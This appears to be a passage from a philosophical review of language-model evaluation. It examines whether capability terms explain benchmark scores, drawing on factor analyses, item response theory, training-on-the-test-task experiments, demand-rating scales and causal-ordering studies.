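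But the claim is about scores. It is that there are two quantities such that every model has some amount of each, and every benchmark score is a weighted sum of the two, on a suitable scale and apart from error. This has the form of a Ramsey sentence. Weighted sums of the scores themselves can serve as the two quantities, so someone who rejects capabilities altogether can accept the claim. They can also leave out the quantities and say only that the table of scores has rank two.

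The factors don't tell us which abilities the models have either. In the small table above, we can give each model a "general strength" and a "lean towards coding". Models A, B and C then have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and leans of 1, 0 and −1. The loadings on strength and lean are 2 and −1 for mathematics, 2 and 1 for coding, and 1 and 0 for knowledge. But we can equally well replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference:

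| Model | Strength | Lean towards coding | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Mathematics has loadings of 0.5 on the sum and 1.5 on the difference, coding has 1.5 and 0.5, and knowledge has 0.5 and 0.5. The sum could naturally be called "coding ability" and the difference "mathematical ability". All three models then have the same coding ability and differ only in mathematical ability, whereas under the earlier description they differ in both general strength and lean. Both descriptions give the same nine scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

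Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose their two axes as Ruan and colleagues did, so that the first explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. All 133 benchmarks then load on the first axis in the same direction and with similar strength, and the best recent models score highest on it, so it is reasonable to call it general capability. The second axis has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web-search and competition mathematics benchmarks at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on this axis. No familiar ability matches this pattern, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it may instead reflect how much a model has practised the kind of task in a benchmark.

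A named capability, unlike an unnamed factor, ought to let us predict performance on tests that don't exist yet. If someone says that a model is good at mathematics, we expect it to do well on a mathematics test written later. BenchPress can't predict anything specific about a new benchmark until some models have taken it, because until then it has no loadings for that benchmark. In one experiment, the median error was 5.8 points when the table contained five models' scores on the target benchmark, and 4.7 when it contained 20.

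So far, capability labels have added little to predictions when scores on other benchmarks are available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on 43 benchmarks after hiding every other benchmark in the same category, such as all the other mathematics tests when the target was a mathematics test. This didn't change the prediction error significantly. Hiding benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target did make predictions worse, whatever their subject. If "mathematics" named a separate ability that mattered for these scores, the other mathematics tests should have been especially useful for predicting them.

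Tests with different subject matter can also have strongly correlated scores. GDPval, which tests tasks from paid work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, have a correlation of 0.99. That figure comes from only five models, all strong, and the best model overall tends to be best at both. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the two tests draw on one specific skill.

Names did help in a different experiment. Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and five similar models, then asked it to predict the hidden scores. With model and benchmark names removed, its median error was 4.70 points, close to BenchPress's. With the names included, the error fell to 3.50. GPT-5.5 may have used its understanding of what each benchmark tests, which is the kind of knowledge a capability term is supposed to convey. It may also have known each model's reputation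 or remembered published scores, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

### Named factors tied to model size

Kearns tried to name the factors and connect them to something outside the score table. Psychologists designed their factor models for people, who don't vary in size a thousandfold as language models do. Kearns argues that when researchers apply these factor models to language models, the dominant factor is a proxy for the number of parameters, as is the first component that Ruan and colleagues extract. On this account, calling the factor "general capability" relabels a quantity that developers choose before training.

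The proposed remedy is a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, with an allowance for measurement error. Principal component analysis has no separate error term and is meant to account for all the variation in the scores, so it can treat a quirk of one benchmark as part of a capability. A factor model with an error term can leave that quirk out, which should help when using the capability to predict scores on a different benchmark.

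Kearns tested this on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The combined model fitted the scores better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it no longer had a dominant factor that served as a proxy for model size. It was also more accurate than observational scaling laws at predicting scores on benchmarks unlike those used to estimate the capabilities.

The better predictions support using these capabilities rather than principal components, but they do not clearly show that using capabilities is better than predicting scores directly. The combined model also uses model size, while principal components are computed from the scores alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra information.

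Isolating what the factors contribute would require comparing them with a predictor that uses both size and the other scores but no factors. The comparison between BenchPress and regression is closer to that, since both start from the same table, and their accuracy differed negligibly.

### Models stronger than any in the table

Most of these tests hide scores of models that resemble others in the table. The predictions would be most useful for a new model that is better than all its predecessors, but the methods are much less reliable in that case. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. Their task was somewhat different: predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of that benchmark's questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse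 and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this task and filling gaps in a score table as two forms of one problem, since both rely on earlier models' results.

The simplest method takes 50 questions at random and uses the average result. The other ten also use earlier models' answers to the full benchmark. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt divided the models at random into earlier and new ones, these methods usually did better than the simple average. They then used the weaker half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30 per cent as the new ones. Average errors for some of the methods, in percentage points, were:

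| Method | Models divided at random | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Latent ability and question difficulty | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Average with a correction from earlier models | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Nine of the ten methods did worse than the simple average on stronger models. The exception was the corrected average, which uses earlier models to estimate whether the 50 questions are easier or harder for the new model than the remaining questions. It beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though by only about 13 per cent overall. Even this method did better on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of earlier ones.

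The method with a latent ability comes from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that includes the Rasch model. It predicted no better than regression when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but on stronger models its error rose by only 1.6 points, while that of regression rose by more than 10. This is the closest these studies come to showing a predictive advantage for an explicit ability term. The result would make sense if ability and difficulty keep their meaning outside the range of past data. However, a method that takes a weighted average of representative questions, with no ability term, had an error of 5.6 on the stronger models. Much of the robustness may therefore come from relying on the new model's own answers instead of extending a straight line. The ability method was also still less accurate than the simple average, which assumes nothing about other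 models.

Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from much weaker models. They used GPT-4's own scores on standard benchmarks as input and fitted an S-curve, which, unlike a straight line, can't predict scores above 100 per cent. Their published success also concerns one prominent model rather than the best 30 per cent of models on each of 19 benchmarks. Both results could hold if the relation between standard benchmarks and agent tasks is more stable than the relation between 50 particular questions and a whole benchmark.

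Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025). For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The figure for ten is misleadingly low because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median of all 21 is the smallest of the other eleven. The reported median of 0.5 points for this model is therefore almost useless as a measure of typical prediction error. The median is more representative for models with many scores, since ten zeros affect it much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had at least 65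 scores, and with ten revealed their median errors were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

The test also divides models by date rather than by strength. Several of the 27, such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, are small models that were weaker than others already in the table. With five scores revealed, the median error was 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano, but 7.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. BenchPress also predicted the newest models' scores better when its table included fairly recent models than when it contained only the oldest third.

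## What it explains to say that a model has a capability

Even if we could predict a model's scores perfectly, we wouldn't know why it gets them. The usual explanation for high scores on mathematics tests is that the model is good at mathematics. Molière made fun of explanations like this in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where doctors examining a medical student ask why opium puts people to sleep. The student answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy.

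Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* recounts that philosophers of the time had the same complaint. John Locke thought that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Nicolas Malebranche objected that philosophers gave fire a separate power for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things. AI researchers do much the same if they name a new capability after every benchmark. Skinner's remark about the pianist's musical ability belongs to this tradition of criticism.

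### Circular, mysterious or merely incomplete

If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably putting people to sleep, the student's answer is circular. If it means opium has some extra property, the answer is mysterious, because the student's only evidence for that property is the sleep it is supposed to explain. The answer also leaves out how opium causes sleep. Opium contains morphine, which binds to receptors in the brain, and a doctor who knows this can look for other drugs that bind to the same receptors or block them.

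Yet the answer isn't completely empty, since it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the patients or the room. If Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah, we learn something from being told that only Laura had taken something with the power to cause sleep. Taylor argues that the student's answer is an explanation if opium's effects depend on such a power, and a good one if the context calls for that kind of information. Doctors normally want a mechanism, so the student's answer can still be the wrong one to give them.

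In the same way, "it scored well because it is good at mathematics" gives little information but can be false, because it rules out some other explanations, such as lenient grading or memorized answers.

### When a capability claim has content

A capability claim goes beyond the scores that prompted it if it meets four conditions:

1. It covers tasks that nobody used to infer the capability.
2. Some possible results would show that it is wrong.
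3. It implies what would happen if someone changed the task or the model.
4. It leaves room for a mechanism, so that researchers can go on to ask what in the model produces the success.

A program that solves mazes shows how a claim can meet the first two. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses this example to distinguish a system's capability from its performance on a test. Suppose the program reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide and fails on larger ones. It will score 80 per cent on a test where 80 per cent of the mazes are that small, and 30 per cent where 30 per cent are. The scores tell us little by themselves, but the claim about size implies both, as well as the score on any other test whose maze sizes we know. The claim would be wrong if the program failed on small mazes or solved much larger ones.

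Expecting a model's success to carry over to new tasks means attributing it to something lasting about the model. Hüttemann's *The Return of Causal Powers?* examines an argument that all scientific extrapolation works this way, because scientists can apply what they learn in one kind of situation to another only if they take laws of nature to ascribe dispositions to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that things can differ in their dispositions without ever having behaved differently. A fragile glass that nobody drops stays as intact as a sturdy one. So two models with identical scores on every test so far may still differ in capability.

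*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) includes the third condition in its definition of a capability. It compares a model's success at a task when the model works unaided, when it receives correct answers to the preliminary steps, and when it receives false ones. For instance, a model might solve 40 per cent of geometry problems unaided and 90 per cent when told the lengths shown in the diagram. This would indicate that it mostly has trouble reading diagrams rather than calculating, which the 40 per cent score alone doesn't show.

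The fourth condition is easy to meet, because it only rules out treating the capability as the end of the enquiry, as Skinner feared people would. The claim that a model "solves mazes up to 20 squares wide" can meet all four conditions even though it contains no theoretical term. So meeting them makes a capability claim informative, but does not show that it refers to anything beyond a pattern in behaviour.

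### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 arithmetic word problems. Someone then rewords every problem without changing the numbers or the answers. A now solves 68 and B solves 45, a gap of more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anyone who explained the original scores by saying that the two models were equally good at arithmetic must now revise that explanation or add to it.

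### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old analysis of human abilities, which holds that a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. On their version, a model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience and don't assume that models have intentions.

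The condition about trying excludes coincidental success. Someone who has memorized which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort them perfectly without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, a model instructed to answer "57" to everything will be right about 23 + 34 without adding. Harding and Sharadin suggest a two-part test. If the model is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of "+". Evaluators discard answers that fail either part and count how many of the rest are correct.

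Rewording the word problems shouldn't matter, but suppose it changes 25 of B's 70 right answers and 25 of its 30 wrong ones. If the remaining 50 answers also pass the other part of the test, B made 50 attempts and succeeded in 45, or 90 per cent. If A's answers pass on 85 problems, of which it got 68 right, its success rate is 80 per cent. B looks better by this measure, although A is clearly more dependable. Harding and Sharadin warn against ascribing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. The example shows that this warning is essential to their method, because the success rate can mislead without the number of attempts.

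B might also do better with a different prompt. If it solves 70 of the reworded problems when asked to write out its working, it already had the ability, and the first prompt didn't elicit it. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to look for the conditions under which each model performs best, instead of giving every model the same prompt.

Separating trying from succeeding gives two explanations for a low score: the model may rarely try, or it may try and fail. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly changes how often it tries to write hate speech, not whether it would succeed. Such a model and one that can't write hate speech may both produce none on a test, but only the first will produce it for someone who gets round the refusals. If training works so well that the model never tries under any prompt, it seems to have lost the ability, even if an attempt would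 succeed. To address this difficulty, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model have some available action by which it would succeed.

Their test uses only inputs and outputs. If it defined trying, we could replace "capability" with observational terms, as we did with "specific gravity". They deny that it defines trying, because two capabilities may produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and researchers may have to look inside the model to tell which one it has.

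### Average scores, item curves and skills

Even an ordinary benchmark score relies on assumptions about what a capability is, argue Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Most evaluations follow classical test theory, which takes each score to be a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson add a term for wording, because language models react to it systematically:

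score = true score + effect of wording + random error

They assume that the effects of wording average zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. But most benchmarks ask each question in only one way, so the effects don't cancel out. If four more rewordings gave the same results as the first, A would average 68.3 over all six versions and B would average 49.2. The original wording would then have raised B's score by about 21 points. This measures how much B's score depends on that wording but doesn't explain why it does.

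Item response theory instead posits an ability θ that determines the chance of a right answer to each question:

P(right answer) = S(aθ − b)

Here S is the S-shaped curve from the compute predictions, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how strongly success depends on ability. In the Rasch model, where a is the same for every question, the number of right answers determines the estimate of θ, so A and B have the same estimated ability. The rewording may have made the questions harder, but it should have made them equally hard for both models, so the scores of 68 and 45 are evidence against explaining both models' results by a single ability. We would need another quantity to explain the difference, perhaps reliance on familiar wording. The ability claim was not empty, because it led to a prediction that failed.

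If *a* differs between questions, two models with equal scores can have different abilities, depending on which questions they got right. Equal scores on two tasks can also indicate different abilities. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting words from a category and at recognizing sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

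Skill-mastery models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. The problem 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires addition and subtraction. A model can slip despite having all the necessary skills, or succeed without them by guessing or using a shortcut. In the example of A and B, we might suppose that the word problems require arithmetic and an understanding of the text, and that only A has both. A then slips on 30 per cent of the original problems and 32 per cent of the reworded ones, while B succeeds by shortcuts on 70 and 45 per cent. We could choose these four rates to fit any four scores, so the fit is no evidence for the explanation. Testing the explanation requires other tasks. If B lacks understanding of the text, it should also do worse on rewordings of other word problems, but not on bare sums.

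Estimates of a capability also depend on which skills the analysis includes. In one analysis, Jo and Wilson treated weak social reasoning as the only possible cause of poor film recommendations. When they added world knowledge as another possible cause, their estimates of the models' social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers were the same. They conclude that no theory of capability is best for every purpose, and ask evaluators to state what a higher score means and check whether their conclusions hold under other theories.

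Some researchers would reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, or that they only need to predict performance in real use. Jo and Wilson answer that using scores in these ways still requires assumptions about which differences between tests are meaningful and which are noise. That is true, but one can make these assumptions without supposing that any ability underlies the scores.

### From a score to a construct

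*The Benchmarking Epistemology* divides the inference from a score to a capability into steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on new questions of the same kind | The test is a large enough random sample, and the model didn't learn from it |
| It would do as well on other benchmarks for the same task | Scores stay similar when the data or the way of asking changes |
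| It is good at the task in general | The questions and the scoring capture what the task involves |
| It has a certain capability | A plausible theory relates the capability to other capabilities, and the tests sample what the theory connects with it |

B's score fails at one of the first two steps. Either B had learned from the test questions, or its success doesn't carry over to other wordings. A's score has passed one check on the second step, but this supports a conclusion only about arithmetic word problems. To draw one about mathematical reasoning, researchers would need a theory of what else mathematical reasoning enables a model to do. They would also have to check that scores correlate, or don't, as the theory implies.

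Evidence that is too weak for one conclusion may still support a more modest one. Researchers who rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet by its original method found that models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images but kept their ranking. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, even though they overstated accuracy on the new images. In the example with A and B, even the ranking doesn't hold, since a tie became a clear lead.

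### Capabilities as summaries

One can accept all these standards of evidence and still doubt that capabilities are more than patterns in behaviour. Freiesleben (2026) defends a view like this in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He rejects Borsboom's requirement that a construct exist and cause the scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute rather than just behave as people do when they reason. On his view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to test results, and people are justified in using the word if it helps them describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

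Some working definitions are even more modest. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a capability "a regularity in model behavior" that appears when researchers group similar questions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires performance to stay well above a baseline and to hold up when the wording changes slightly. By that standard, A probably has the capability and B doesn't. Saying so adds nothing to a full list of their scores, but it conveniently tells someone choosing between the models that A's success is less likely to depend on how they phrase a question.

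However, a summary is unlikely to be a cause. Freiesleben himself notes that a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another. If A's capability is only its pattern of success, we can say that its latest success fits the pattern, but not that the capability produced it. This is still an explanation on Hempel's account if the pattern is a general law, but not on an account that requires a cause.

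A mechanism could supply the cause and make the capability term unnecessary. Suppose researchers found that B had stored the original problems with their answers, and that rewording the problems kept it from retrieving 25 of the answers. "B is bad at arithmetic" would then add as little to the explanation of those errors as "dormitive virtue" adds once we know about morphine. According to Freiesleben, research into the inner workings of language models has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition or the location of Paris, and not for reasoning in general. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces the dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Finding a mechanism may therefore not settle whether it counts as a human-like capacity.

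Knowing the mechanisms need not make the general term useless either. Morphine and some antihistamines make people drowsy by acting on different receptors, but doctors still call both sedating because they use the word to predict the effect of either drug. Two models might likewise do arithmetic by different computations and both still answer correctly when the problems are reworded. Describing each computation would explain that model's answers, but we would still need a term for what the two models have in common. The deflationary view can allow for such a term, since they may share only a pattern of success.

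There would be a stronger case for treating a capability as a cause if one part of a model contributed to many mathematical tasks and changing that part changed performance on all of them. "Mathematical ability" could then name whatever that part does, much as Lewis thought a theoretical term names whatever occupies its causal role. If each task depended on separate parts of the model, the term would only be a label for a list of successes.

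## Experiments that test capability explanations (2024 to 2026)

"Iron sinks in water" is true of solid lumps but false of a hollow sphere. The law about specific gravity is true of both, so it can explain why hollowing out the iron made it float. To explain something, we usually need to know what would have happened under different conditions, and we can't learn that from a relation that fails under those conditions. For the same reason, a relation that still holds when developers change how they train their models explains more than one that doesn't, even if both have predicted scores equally well so far.

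Researchers can apply this standard to language models by changing the training or the task and checking which relations still hold. The standard doesn't automatically favour capability terms, since the law about floating is just as stable when "weight divided by volume" replaces "specific gravity".

### When developers began training for the tests

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how the relation between compute and benchmark scores changed when developers started preparing models for benchmarks. From late 2023, technical reports began to describe these practices. Some developers added instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text, and some chose the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating,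 because a model can practise answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones on the test.

They took 56 base models, which have been through pretraining only, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted this equation to the scores:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above r. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

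They then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and retested them. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only slightly. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
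|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After practice, only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. Most practice questions had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

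Newer and older models may differ in many ways besides practice, so the researchers also reproduced the gap by giving copies of older models practice and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' advantage over older ones. When the originals and the copies all practised further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks. This is strong evidence that practice is enough to produce an advantage of this size.

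The evidence that practice accounts for the whole advantage is weaker. On GSM8K, everything else about the newer models contributed an estimated zero points, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so other improvements could have added as much as 6 points. The estimate also assumes that additional practice stops helping after a while, and that practice after pretraining works like practice during it.

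Practice also affects how much training compute models need before an ability seems to appear. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations. After the models practised on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at roughly a twentieth of that compute. Log compute then accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. The Pythia models, which had done no better than guessing at any size, followed much the same trend after practice as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models.

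The law relating compute alone to scores failed after the change in training, but a law relating both compute and practice to scores largely held. This second law has no capability term, and adding one wouldn't improve its predictions here. The amount of practice is a fact about a model's history rather than an ability, though outsiders can't observe it because developers rarely publish their training data and nobody has settled exactly which data count as practice.

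### The same questions in another format

The newer models might simply have seen the test questions during training. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the tests. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models' advantage at equal compute, in percentage points, depended almost entirely on the format:

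| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

If the newer models had memorized the questions and answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats. A better explanation is that they are more skilled at answering multiple-choice questions. This is a narrow capability claim, but it has content because it covers several benchmarks and the change of format could have shown it to be wrong. However, one can predict the same results without mentioning an ability, by saying that practice with multiple-choice questions raises multiple-choice scores. This explanation also identifies where the advantage came from.

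These results suggest that a model's knowledge is separate from its skill with a format. If they were completely separate, a model that had learned a fact and could handle a format could give the fact in that format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests this by tracking when individual facts became retrievable in six formats during a model's training. Once a fact was retrievable in another format and the model could handle the target format, the fact became retrievable in the target format by the expected time in 72 per cent of cases for multiple-choice questions, but only 32 per cent for sentence completion. "The model knows this fact" is therefore a poor explanation of its answers unless we specify the format, and a separate record for each format is a safer basis for prediction.

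### Equal preparation and the second factor

Unequal practice may also account for some of the patterns in benchmark scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) investigated this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after this training.

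Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of 24 per cent of model pairs before the preparation and 12 per cent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

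The table of scores also came closer to rank one:

| Models | Preparation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | None | 70% | 13% |
| All 61 | Equal | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen only | None | 74% | 9% |
| Qwen only | Equal | 93% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of the variation in scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggest that the components after the first may reflect how much each model had trained on benchmark-like tasks. This makes it more plausible that BenchPress's second factor also reflects such training. But the BenchPress table covers much stronger models and includes tests of web search and agent work, and outsiders can't retrain most of those models to check this.

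Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt could largely predict the new rankings from measurements made before the extra training, which suggests that the training revealed the agreement rather than created it. They measured each model's perplexity on texts written in 2025, after all the models had been released. The average τ between these perplexity rankings and the benchmark rankings after the extra training was 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 for models with instruction training. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed somewhat to the agreement, since they left out six on which training behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve.

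*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning without a training set produced a similar gain in agreement between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. So the models seem to have lacked familiarity with the tasks more than knowledge they could have learned from training examples.

After equal preparation, a single dominant factor remains, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call model potential. A dominant factor may be little more than log compute, as with the general capability that Ruan and colleagues extracted, so its size alone doesn't show what it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) nevertheless treats such a factor as strong evidence for a general capability, because it accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks,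 with no equal preparation. Model potential rises with compute, so a direct predictor may need no general quantity besides compute. "Potential" also has an explicit definition in observational terms, as the score a model gets after a fixed amount of preparation, so the term can be eliminated just as "specific gravity" can.

Equal preparation made the label "mathematics" more informative. Before it, GSM8K and MathQA agreed less with each other (a τ of 0.55) than they did on average with the commonsense benchmarks (0.64). Afterwards they agreed with each other at 0.84, and at no more than 0.77 on average with any other category. Unequal practice may partly explain why Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions of mathematics scores hardly changed when they hid all the other mathematics tests. This comparison rests on one pair of benchmarks, so it only hints that "mathematics" names something that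 unequal practice had obscured. The other categories show no such clear pattern.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

Another way to test capability terms is to see whether they help predict performance on tasks that the predictor was not trained on. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for rating how much a question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

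They use the ratings to define a model's abilities. For each scale, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher and find the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Like the largest maze that a program can solve, this figure shouldn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low.

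To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions and trained three kinds of predictor for each model. One used only the 19 ratings. Another used averages of standard word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. The third was a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to predict success from the text of the question. They scored each predictor by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it answered wrongly. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models:

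| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Word vectors | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the trained language model did, though their probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks, the ratings did better for 13 of the 15 models. When Zhou and colleagues held out entire benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to about 0.75, while the other two predictors' scores fell much more. The relation between named demands and success therefore generalizes to new tasks better than the relations the other predictors learned from the text.

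This result supports using the vocabulary of capabilities, but it doesn't clearly support positing capabilities themselves. Each predictor takes facts about the questions and predicts success directly from them, without estimating an ability. Zhou and colleagues can also predict success by comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands, but they consider the trained predictor better. The demand ratings also come from an agreed procedure. Five people who applied the rubrics agreed well with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus. The demands can therefore count as observational terms by Hempel's standard, which makes the best-performing method a direct predictor with well-chosen inputs.

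The inputs were well chosen partly because they came from theories of human and animal abilities, which is the kind of fruitfulness Hempel had in mind. But part of the advantage may come from using GPT-4o as the rater. It is much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model that judged questions from their text, and may be better at recognizing a hard question. A fairer comparison would use GPT-4o's rating of each question's overall difficulty. If that rating predicted success on new tasks equally well, the 18 named scales would add nothing to the predictions.

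Larger models have more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step are better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, though only about 300 questions test the last of these. Size and reasoning training therefore affect the scales in different proportions, and by Miller's test one intermediate quantity can't account for both effects. This is a reason to use at least two capability terms if we use any. A sceptic can still describe the same pattern without them, as the effects of two kinds of training on several kinds of question.

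### Whether one capability affects another

A theory of capabilities could describe how they influence one another as well as list them. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) report a causal order from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. If they are right, training that improves a model's instruction-following should also improve its mathematical reasoning, while training in mathematics alone should not change its instruction-following.

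Jin and colleagues inferred this order from benchmark scores, so it depends on assumptions about how the scores arise, including that each score is a weighted sum of a few latent capabilities. They also have to control for the base model that each version comes from, because versions of a strong base model tend to be good at both mathematics and following instructions. The two would therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

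Correlations within one group of models can't show which capability affects which. Suppose that, among versions of one base model, instruction-following and mathematics each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If instruction-following affects mathematics, then

mathematics = 0.6 × instruction-following + other influences

but the equation with the two capabilities exchanged fits just as well. Jin and colleagues overcome this by using differences between base models. Suppose that the versions of another base model vary more in instruction-following, with a variance of 4, and that nothing else differs. The first equation still holds, with the same 0.6. The variance of mathematics is now 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 = 2.08, and the covariance is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The slope in the exchanged equation is therefore 2.4 / 2.08, or about 1.15, instead of 0.6. Only the equation with the correct causal direction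 survives the change.

This is a good way to find which capability affects the other if the base models differ in the right respects. It goes wrong if they also differ in how strongly one capability affects the other, or if something besides the base model influences both capabilities. For instance, a developer with better training data might improve both mathematics and instruction-following in versions of the same base model.

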